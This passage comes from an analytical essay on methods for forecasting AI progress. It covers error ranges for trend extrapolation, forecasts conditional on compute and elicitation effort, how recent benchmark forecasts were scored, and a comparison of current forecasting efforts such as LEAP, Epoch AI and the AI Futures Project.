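With the estimate of 9% per point, acceleration is far from sustaining itself in the first two rows, just short of it in the third, and self-sustaining in the last. Research effort may now be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster, the return to research is lower and the thresholds are higher.

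An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If most of the fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, the current figure would be close to 17%, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even then, the faster progress might not last. Suppose that training has two parts that each take half of the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If they reduced that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would double, and any further gains would have to come from the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because agents do best where a computer can quickly check the result, such as whether a program runs faster. For the same reason, AI might become much better at optimising algorithms while improving slowly at jobs whose results are harder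 to check.

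## From a model to a forecast with a range

A fitted relation between performance and resources isn't yet a forecast. The forecaster still has to decide how much compute, data and effort developers will use, and to estimate how far off the result might be. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose input scenarios, for example that training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, or that it only doubles.
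2. Project performance under each scenario.
3. Add error, which turns each projection into a range with a stated probability.
4. Backtest the method by fitting it to data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with later results.
5. Publish the forecast, with its conditions and a rule for judging it.
6. Score it when the results come in.
7. Refit the relation to the new data and forecast again.

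Brundage extended his Atari trends without calculating any error. In January 2017, he suggested that future forecasts use a method from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which estimates a forecast's error from how irregular past progress was and how many years of data there are.

### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the price by 10% this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. To forecast, they take the latest cost and extend the average yearly change. The error of this forecast has the variance

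K² × (t + t²/m)

where t is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of data, and K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. The t comes from future shocks, one for each year. The t²/m comes from misjudging the drift, because a small mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year. With ten years of data, the formula gives these values:

| Years ahead | Future shocks (t) | Misjudged drift (t²/10) | Typical error, compared with one year ahead |
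|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.3 |

More years of data reduce only the error in the estimated drift. Forty years of data instead of ten would make the typical five-year error just 13% smaller. Many AI benchmarks last only a few years before models master them, and with three years of data, the typical five-year error is a third larger than with ten. Testing more models within those three years doesn't help much, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values.

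Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. For a technology that irregular, a forecast of $1 in five years, based on ten years of data, has a range of about $0.44 to $2.27 at two standard errors either way.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Using five years of changes at a time, they made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. The errors grew roughly as predicted as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implied. The shocks weren't independent, and an unusually good year tended to follow another good year. Correcting for this widens the range in the solar example to about $0.34 to $2.91.

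They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in a typical year, and its K was 0.83, over five times that of solar panels. If AI follows the same pattern, forecasts of its rapid progress should have wide ranges.

These ranges still leave out some uncertainty. The formula assumes that the drift never changes. Some of the 53 technologies did have lasting changes of trend, and the corrected range allows for changes of that size, but not for larger ones. Farmer and Lafond also chose the 53 with hindsight, dropping 13 technologies whose full records showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster with only the early data couldn't have known which ones to drop.

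The formula also suits costs better than test scores, because a cost can keep halving but a score cannot exceed 100%. For AI, it makes more sense to apply the formula to the Epoch Capabilities Index or the logarithm of a time horizon and then convert the result into a score.

### Making the forecast depend on an input

Extending a trend over time also means assuming that inputs will keep growing as they have. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) replaced time with an input, cumulative production (the total number of units ever made). They estimated that the price of solar panels falls by about 23% each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production grew by about 37% a year, so prices fell by about 11% a year. The same relation gives the kind of conditional forecast Brundage wanted. If production had grown half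 as fast (about 17% a year, since the halving applies to the logarithm), prices would have fallen by about 6% a year.

The error then depends on the scenario. If the input keeps growing at its past rate, the formula is the same as before. If it grows f times as fast, the variance becomes

K² × (t + f² × t²/m)

where K now measures the changes in cost that the input doesn't explain. With ten years of data, doubling the growth of the input makes the typical five-year error 41% larger, and halving it makes the error 13% smaller. This is because a mistake in the estimated effect of the input matters more when the input grows more. So a forecast for a boom in compute should have a wider range than one for a slowdown, even if the relation holds in both.

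Lafond and colleagues forecast the costs of 51 products from production and from time. The production forecasts were only slightly more accurate, even though they used actual future production. This is because cumulative production usually grows smoothly. If production and time rise together, we can't tell from the data which one lowers the cost. Large fluctuations in production would separate the two effects, but for most of the products, production fluctuated little.

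Training compute has also grown fairly steadily, so forecasts of AI have the same problem. A time trend is simpler and about as accurate as long as inputs stay on their usual path. Predicting the effect of a chip shortage requires a forecast conditional on compute, and the assumption that compute causes progress. Progress probably also causes some of the growth in compute, because better models attract money for more of it. Lafond and colleagues treated future production as known, so their forecast error excludes uncertainty about production.

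### Forecasts at two levels of effort

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives forecasts for agents at two levels of effort. Agents are language models that work through a task by running commands and reading the results. An agent's score depends on elicitation, the work people put into drawing out a model's ability with better prompts, tools and harnesses.

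They first compared six forecasting methods. Each starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four use a straight line to predict the model's general ability, then an S-shaped curve to get from ability to score. They measured ability with either an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in benchmark scores.

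For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period across six benchmarks.

| Measure of ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
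|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods both start from the release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. The date is useful as long as both continue to improve at the usual rate, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate what would happen if only one of them slowed. They chose the method with dates and Elo ratings for their forecasts, even though PC-1 did slightly better, because nearly every leading model had a public Elo rating, while companies had mostly stopped publishing their training compute.

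The low-effort scores came from 17 models run in one simple harness with two command-line tools and a file editor, with each run limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-effort data added the best public scores, which often came from harnesses designed for the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one, so the extra effort nearly doubled its score.

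The high level also includes more inference compute, because many of the best harnesses let a model make several attempts. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.60 in the best of 16 two-hour attempts, at an estimated cost of $600. A newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 in the best of 128 half-hour attempts, at a cost of about $1,300. A full forecast would separate the human work from the number of attempts, as Brundage separated effort from hardware.

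### How the forecasts did

Pimpale and colleagues predicted that high effort would yield scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, in January 2026. The best scores by the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The first forecast was about 6 points too high and the second about 16 too low. These errors are similar to the backtest's typical error of 9.5 points, which is respectable given that some of the backtests looked only two months ahead.

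RE-Bench had no public high-effort scores, so the forecast of 0.73 was based on METR's results, which involved little elicitation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 1.13 on five of the seven problems by the end of 2025. The central forecast for reaching 1 was December 2026, a year too late. The result was inside the 95% range, but that range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so the result was unlikely to fall outside it.

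The low-effort forecast of 54% on SWE-bench Verified is harder to judge because it applies to one harness. *AI in 2025* gives scores of 74% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus late that year, below the best public result. If those scores came from a similarly simple harness, the forecast was 20 points too low, perhaps because newer models need less help from a harness. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, since almost all their data came from before models were trained to reason at length.

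Their ranges don't include this possibility. The ranges come from bootstrapping, or refitting the curves 10,000 times to random resamples of the data. This shows how much the forecast depends on the particular models in the sample. But every refit uses the same kind of curve and the same past trend, so a new way of training models could push the result outside the range.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified suggests that the next refit should use a ceiling below 100%. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could rise to 100%, but OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in at least 16% of the problems. A lower ceiling would have flattened the curve earlier. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained why scores fell short of the forecast. It cited earlier estimates of a 5 to 10% error rate and noted that models had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. But even with a ceiling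 of 87%, a forecast of 87% would look too high, because the curve approaches its ceiling without reaching it.

Other forecasters made the same mistake on this benchmark. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her own 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and had greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She then used another two-step method to forecast 2026 benchmark scores, extending the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimating the scores from it.

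### If compute grows more slowly

Companies might not be able to keep increasing their compute at the past rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. They make four assumptions:

- The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute.
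- Efficiency improves through experiments, and the compute available for experiments, E, is what limits progress. Improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.
- Training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g.
- The time horizon and total research compute both grew at constant rates in the past, roughly from 2019 to 2025.

The second assumption gives the growth rate of efficiency:

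growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

λ measures how much research speeds up when compute increases, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A rises quickly, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, so the growth rate of A falls. It settles when the top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires β × (growth of A) = λ × g, so A grows at a rate of (λ/β) × g.

If 1% more training compute makes the horizon q percent longer, then

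growth of horizon = q × (growth of C + growth of A) = q × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, so q must have been constant too. If q stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the horizon's growth rate and lengthen its doubling time from seven months to 14. Whitfill and colleagues estimate q at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute, which fits their observation that the two have grown at nearly the same rate.

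The same framework gives an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of about 2-fold to 37-fold. That range is almost as wide as the spread among the published estimates.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether q is constant. The models within each family used the same methods but different amounts of compute. After allowing for different starting levels, a common slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The gains levelled off for the largest models, possibly because the Llama models all trained on the same text regardless of size. When the researchers corrected for this with DeepMind's scaling law, the figure rose to 95%. They estimated most of these horizons from other benchmarks, though, and don't consider the evidence decisive.

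The test also covers only the link between training compute and the horizon. It provides no evidence for the more disputed claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. If researchers' labour matters too, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues also leave out of their forecast any self-sustaining acceleration driven by AI systems doing the research, so the forecast holds only until one begins.

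Their scenario uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, then grows more slowly. They assumed that growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the usual pace.

In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-week horizon comes two years late, while a one-month horizon at 80% reliability comes seven years late. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. A working month is about four working weeks, so going from a one-week to a one-month horizon takes about two doublings. The delay grows by about two years between those milestones, so each doubling after the slowdown adds about a year to the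 delay.

The delays are sensitive to small changes in the model. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed diminishing returns to compute, a possibility suggested by the levelling off in their data, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. A faster starting trend would shorten the delay. Their baseline has the horizon doubling every seven months, but METR's results suggested perhaps four months in 2024. At that pace, AI might reach a one-week and even a one-month horizon before compute growth slows, and the delay would largely disappear.

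Steady growth in compute also makes the central claim hard to test. The horizon and compute both follow nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, as do cost and production in most of Lafond's data. A slowdown in compute growth would show whether the horizon depends on compute, but by then the forecast would be less useful.

### A partial table of attainable performance

Together, the two studies give part of the table that Brundage's proposal calls for. The standard harness column covers both METR's usual testing methods and Pimpale's simple harness. The slower growth is the slowdown OpenAI projects from around 2028.

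| What is forecast | Inputs | Simple or standard harness | Best public harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | past trend | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench, January 2026 | past trend | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench, January 2026 | past trend | 0.73 | unknown |
| Year of a one-month horizon at 50% | past trend | 2029 | unknown |
| Year of a one-month horizon at 50% | slower compute growth | 2033 | unknown |
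| Any of the three benchmarks | slower compute growth | unknown | unknown |
| Any of these measures | past trend in compute, less new data | unknown | unknown |

Some of the gaps would be fairly easy to fill. METR could test several models with both a standard harness and a heavily tuned one, and forecasters could then extend the two trends separately. The benchmark forecasts use the release date as their only input, so filling in the row for slower compute growth would require a method that separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Outsiders can't fill in the last row, because companies rarely disclose what data they train on, and a scaling law for loss doesn't reliably predict how well an agent will do.

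### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

All these methods need scores to start from. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues that these methods fail for tasks at which AI still scores close to zero, and that most of AI's future economic value will come from such tasks. Erdil accepts that trends are often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level.

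His evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would resemble the AI of the time. In 2013, an influential economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to what programmers could specify in rules, but deep learning then made much of this unnecessary. In a 2016 article, the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The list didn't include answering questions, programming, mathematics or generating images, which were among the best-known uses of AI within a decade.

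Erdil sees the same mistake in economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate leaves out every task that AI learns to do during that time, though Erdil considers it reasonable for slightly better language models. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks (measured by wages) that language models could affect, and assumed that 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable to automate. If costs on these tasks fall by about 15%, productivity on them rises by about 18%, which makes the whole economy roughly 0.8% more productive.

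For tasks that AI can't do, Erdil recommends starting from the human brain, which shows what resources are enough. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Leading AI systems already have this much compute, and on most tasks they have at least as much data as a person. Since they still can't match people at everything, Erdil concludes that they lack a good enough learning algorithm.

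Erdil then estimates how long it will take to find one. Evolution found the brain's algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit he derives from physics. AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between the amount used so far and 10⁴⁵. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 steps, which gives them a 16 to 20% chance of success by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

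This forecast is also conditional, and cruder than the trends it replaces. The answer depends mainly on the upper limit and on the assumption that every step is equally likely. With a limit of 10⁴⁰, the chance before halving would be 21 to 30%. The calculation also produces a single date for human-level AI, which Brundage considered the wrong thing to ask for. Erdil's approach is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will master tasks. He expects AI to match people sooner where it has plenty of data and human brains have no special advantage, as in scientific reasoning, and later in perception and movement, which evolution has had much longer to refine.

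Erdil's examples are also weaker evidence against trend forecasting than they first appear. Frey and Osborne, Ng and Acemoglu didn't fit a trend to performance and extend it, which would at least have allowed for improvement. They assumed that what AI could do at one time would change little, which is the habit Brundage had criticised in theories of automation.

Brundage replies to objections like this that even a naive model is often better than no model, because the usual alternative is intuition. The results for 2025 only partly support this. The actual Cybench score was 82%, and Pimpale's forecast of 66% was slightly closer than the median of 62% in a survey of 421 people. Epoch AI suspects that the survey forecasts were low partly because some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend. On RE-Bench, however, the survey's median of 1.1 was almost exactly right. Pimpale's model gave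 0.73, which was too low, but that figure assumed little elicitation.

Neither trends nor intuition help much in forecasting performance on a task on which every model scores zero. In Epoch AI's backtests, curves fitted to models that were close to guessing couldn't predict when scores would start to rise. A forecaster can begin with Erdil's reasoning and a very wide range, then switch to a trend once models succeed occasionally. Waiting until then may not leave much time, because the best score on a steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI could go from 20% to 80% in under a year.

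## Which forecasts are made today, and why full models are rare

Brundage proposed that forecasters publish regularly, cover several domains, give ranges, and show how the result depends on compute, data and effort. Far more people forecast AI progress now than in 2016, and each of these practices has become fairly common, but none of the main current efforts combines all four.

### Forecasting from the inputs

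Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, first extends the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and examines whether anything is likely to interrupt them before 2030. It then forecasts capabilities in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, using benchmark trends where possible.

On these trends, developers will train the largest models of 2030 with about 1,000 times the compute used for the leading models when Epoch AI was writing. The chips and buildings for such a run would cost about $200 billion. A thousandfold increase over five years means about fourfold growth each year, but Epoch AI expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow only 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold over the five years. A leading training run used about 2.5% of that stock, so its share would have to rise to almost 40% by 2030 unless training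 runs get longer.

These forecasts are conditional, as Brundage wanted, but they cover only one path, in which scaling continues. Epoch AI names several things that could change that path, including a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, shortages of chips or power, and the automation of AI research. It treats better algorithms mainly as ways of using more compute, so research effort has little separate role in its forecasts.

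Epoch AI presents its results as a minimum because they cover only tasks on which AI has already started to improve. It doesn't try to forecast when general human-level AI will arrive. It also distinguishes what AI can do from how that will affect the world. For example, the drugs that regulators approve by 2030 are already in development, so under current rules better models will have little effect on which ones are approved.

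### A regular panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) relies on people's judgement instead. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI researchers, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions.

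For many questions, participants give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. When experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist with in 2030, their median 50th percentile is 18%. Their median 25th percentile is 9%, so the typical expert sees a 75% chance that the share will be at least that high. Participants also explain their reasoning. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

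This design separates two kinds of uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in the forecasts came from people's uncertainty about their own answers, and 51% from disagreement between people. A survey that collected only one number from each person would miss the first kind.

LEAP ran nine surveys between June 2025 and June 2026, but most of the questions are new each time, and the panel can update a forecast only when a question is repeated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the eighth survey was the first to repeat one. Experts rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months.

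The panel also forecasts some inputs. In the fourth survey, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts in 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency's projections ranged from 62 to 108. LEAP collects forecasts of benchmark scores separately, so they don't show what score the same experts would expect with 62 gigawatts or with 108. LEAP could find this out by adding a few questions.

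LEAP has asked experts to forecast the consequences of slow and rapid AI progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Institute reports that the median expert expected the FBI to record $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. Brundage wanted to predict progress itself from the resources available, so the two kinds of forecast would complement each other.

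The wording of questions matters too. The first survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The Institute revised its description after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

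### How LEAP has done so far

Respondents to the eighth survey predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours. With more than seven months of the year left, that was already above the public's forecast and within 10% of the experts'.

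The experts' forecast implies about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's long-run rate from 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The final figure may be hard to establish, because METR's estimates for the newest models have become unreliable.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to reconcile with the trend. Their median year for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, so the experts' two medians imply that the doubling time will lengthen from seven months to around three years. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, and somebody who thinks progress might stall would give a later date. But a slowdown that large needs a reason,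 and the experts would have had to state one if they had used a model based on inputs.

In a second case, from the fourth survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

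The forecast did miss, but by less than it appears. The test had only 15 problems at this level, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note below the post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved two that none of them had. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and a lucky result becomes more likely when several companies test models. The problems also change, so later scores could be lower, but the question will still resolve at 33% or higher because it counts the best result.

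An earlier tournament gives similar evidence. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts had given a 25% probability to the result that occurred on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and superforecasters had given it 7.2%. For QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, the figures were 43.5% and 20.1%. Both groups also underestimated progress on a maths benchmark. These are only a few questions, but the errors were all underestimates, the opposite of Brundage's in 2017.

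### Forecasts of dates and events

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate programming and then the rest of AI research, and plans to update its forecasts quarterly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term for AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

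Kokotajlo explains each change, so readers can see how much depends on data and how much on judgement. New METR results led him to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. If the doubling time stays constant, roughly a third of the change in his date therefore came from a new opinion about what the job requires.

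The project's model uses inputs. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its original version used time horizons to determine how much effective compute an automated coder would need. But effective compute combines better algorithms with more computation in a single measure, and the forecast covers one line of progress. The update was late because the project had been busy with other publications.

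Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are updated more continuously, since people can revise their answers at any time while a question is open. The questions cover benchmarks and many other subjects, and people usually answer with a probability or a range. However, the site's best-known AI questions are about when the first general AI system will arrive, and Brundage found forecasting a single date like this unhelpful.

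The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses since 2018. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half. Of the ten predictions graded most recently, two were hits, five were partial successes and three were misses.

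These predictions come without probabilities, so the hit rate says little about skill. Being right 48% of the time is excellent for long shots and poor for safe bets. Most of the predictions concern events such as acquisitions, laws or lawsuits. The few that specify resources show how difficult such forecasts are to judge:

- In 2021, the report predicted that small hybrid networks would match the best ImageNet score with a tenth of the parameters. The record was 90.88%, from a network with 2.44 billion. The graders recorded a hit because Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% with 475 million, which is a slightly lower score with about a fifth of the parameters.
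- In 2022, it predicted that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as Chinchilla. The graders recorded another hit because GPT-4 reportedly used about 13 trillion tokens, or 9.3 times as many. OpenAI has not published the figure.

One open prediction for 2027 is closer to Brundage's idea: an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on models when both have equal time and compute.

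### Official estimates and scenarios

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how quickly they are improving at cybersecurity tasks. It measures this as the time it takes for the length of task a model can complete to double. Because the Institute tests some models before their release, it can notice a change in the trend earlier than most outsiders. The doubling time describes past progress and becomes a forecast only if someone extends the trend over a stated period.

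The International AI Safety Report 2026, which experts prepared for an international group of governments, draws on four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its current pace or accelerates. Governments can use them to check whether a policy would work in very different futures. But the report treats all four as plausible without giving probabilities, so nobody will be able to score its accuracy afterwards.

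| Effort | What it forecasts | How often | Several domains? | Ranges? | Depends on stated inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2030 study | resources and capabilities | once | yes | for some figures | one path, continued scaling |
| LEAP | benchmarks, adoption, social effects | roughly every six weeks | yes | yes | no, but some questions assume slow or rapid progress |
| AI Futures Project | dates of automated coding and expert-level AI | roughly quarterly | no | yes | yes, on effective compute |
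| Metaculus | dates, scores and events | continuously | yes | yes | rarely |
| State of AI Report | events in the next year | yearly | yes | no | rarely |
| UK AI Security Institute | recent trends in cybersecurity skills | occasionally | mostly one | no dated forecast | no |
| International AI Safety Report | scenarios for 2030 | yearly | yes | scenarios without probabilities | in general terms |

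Epoch AI's study comes closest to the proposal, because it starts from separate trends for compute and data and forecasts performance in several domains. It would come closer if Epoch AI repeated it every year and added a scenario in which compute grows half as fast. The studies by Pimpale et al. and Whitfill et al. vary effort or compute, but they were one-off papers, and nobody has promised to update them.

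### Few people are rewarded for explaining progress

Full models are rare partly because of what AI researchers choose to study. Brundage wrote in 2018 that most AI papers aim to make systems slightly better. Few try to work out how much hardware, algorithms, data and tuning contributed to past improvements, or to project those contributions forward. A new record is also easier to publicise than an explanation of old ones. Explaining old records can be expensive because researchers have to rebuild old systems and train them at many sizes. They may still finish without a result that beats the current best.

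Two years later, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) confirmed in *Forecasting AI Progress* that modelling "has seen few efforts". They invited 32 experts to help set a research agenda for the field. Fifteen suggested questions and methods, and twelve then rated the suggestions from 1 to 5. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted more complex models with several inputs, like the one Brundage had proposed.

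The experts were less enthusiastic, rating the question of how to model AI progress 3.76 for importance and 3.21 for feasibility, against averages of 3.83 and 3.35. With nine raters, such small differences mean little, but modelling clearly wasn't a priority. The top question, at 4.62 for importance, was how best to validate forecasts. Among methods, extrapolation scored 4.40 for feasibility, so extending a trend looked easier than modelling.

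Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggested forecasting a language benchmark from the sizes of the largest model and the largest cleaned dataset, as a simple first experiment. Research on scaling laws has since gone well beyond this, so modelling is no longer as neglected as it was in 2020. But most of the new work covers compute and data in language models and leaves out effort.

More money would help, and the amounts are small by the AI industry's standards. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the expert panel. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every 14 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The work also needs lasting funding. RAND, an American research organisation, has closed its public forecasting platform after seven seasons, in which 3,433 forecasters made 200,901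 forecasts. Its archive preserves the scores, but nobody can update a forecast there.

### The missing figures

Even a well-funded modeller lacks much of the necessary data. Papers often omit test conditions, which is why Brundage and Bellemare had trouble determining how much practice A3C had needed. Brundage thought he would have written more precise forecasts if the field had agreed on evaluation standards. Journals and conferences could solve most of this problem by requiring authors to report the compute, data and number of runs behind each score.

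Training compute is a larger gap, because companies have mostly stopped publishing it. Outsiders can still estimate it for the closed models of 2026, but they have better evidence about companies than about individual models. Epoch AI can estimate a company's total compute from spending, chip sales and data centres. That total is an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run, often a very loose one.

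For example, an outsider who assigned all of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute to released models would have overestimated their training compute about tenfold, because most of the R&D compute reportedly went into experiments and other work. By Cunningham's estimate, an error of that size corresponds to about a year of recent progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model fitted to such figures could easily attribute a gain from better methods to compute, or the reverse.

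Companies keep these figures private partly because competitors could learn from them. Competitors could learn little about a company's current plans from two-year-old figures, which are still as useful as new ones for fitting a curve. Companies could publish training compute and dataset sizes after a delay, or give them to an independent body that published only the fitted relation.

Effort is harder to disclose because often nobody has recorded it, as METR found with the NanoGPT contest. Companies know how many people they employ, but seldom how long those people spent tuning a system for one benchmark. Recording effort may become easier as AI agents do more of the work, because their attempts generate a log of tokens and costs, while a person's failed experiment can leave no trace. The logs belong to the companies, so outsiders could still be unable to find out how much effort was spent.

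### Short records

Modellers also need a long series of results on one scale, such as the ratings of chess programs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997.

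Most current benchmarks saturate too soon to provide a record like that. LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems, which makes memorised answers less useful, but scores from different sets may not be comparable.

Funding can lengthen these records somewhat. Researchers can run old models on new benchmarks if the developers keep those models available, and combined scales such as Epoch AI's can link tests from different years. But researchers can't recover results that nobody collected, such as how a 2022 model would have performed with several months of expert tuning. Some of the loss is unavoidable because fast progress makes benchmarks obsolete.

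### What laboratories can forecast for themselves

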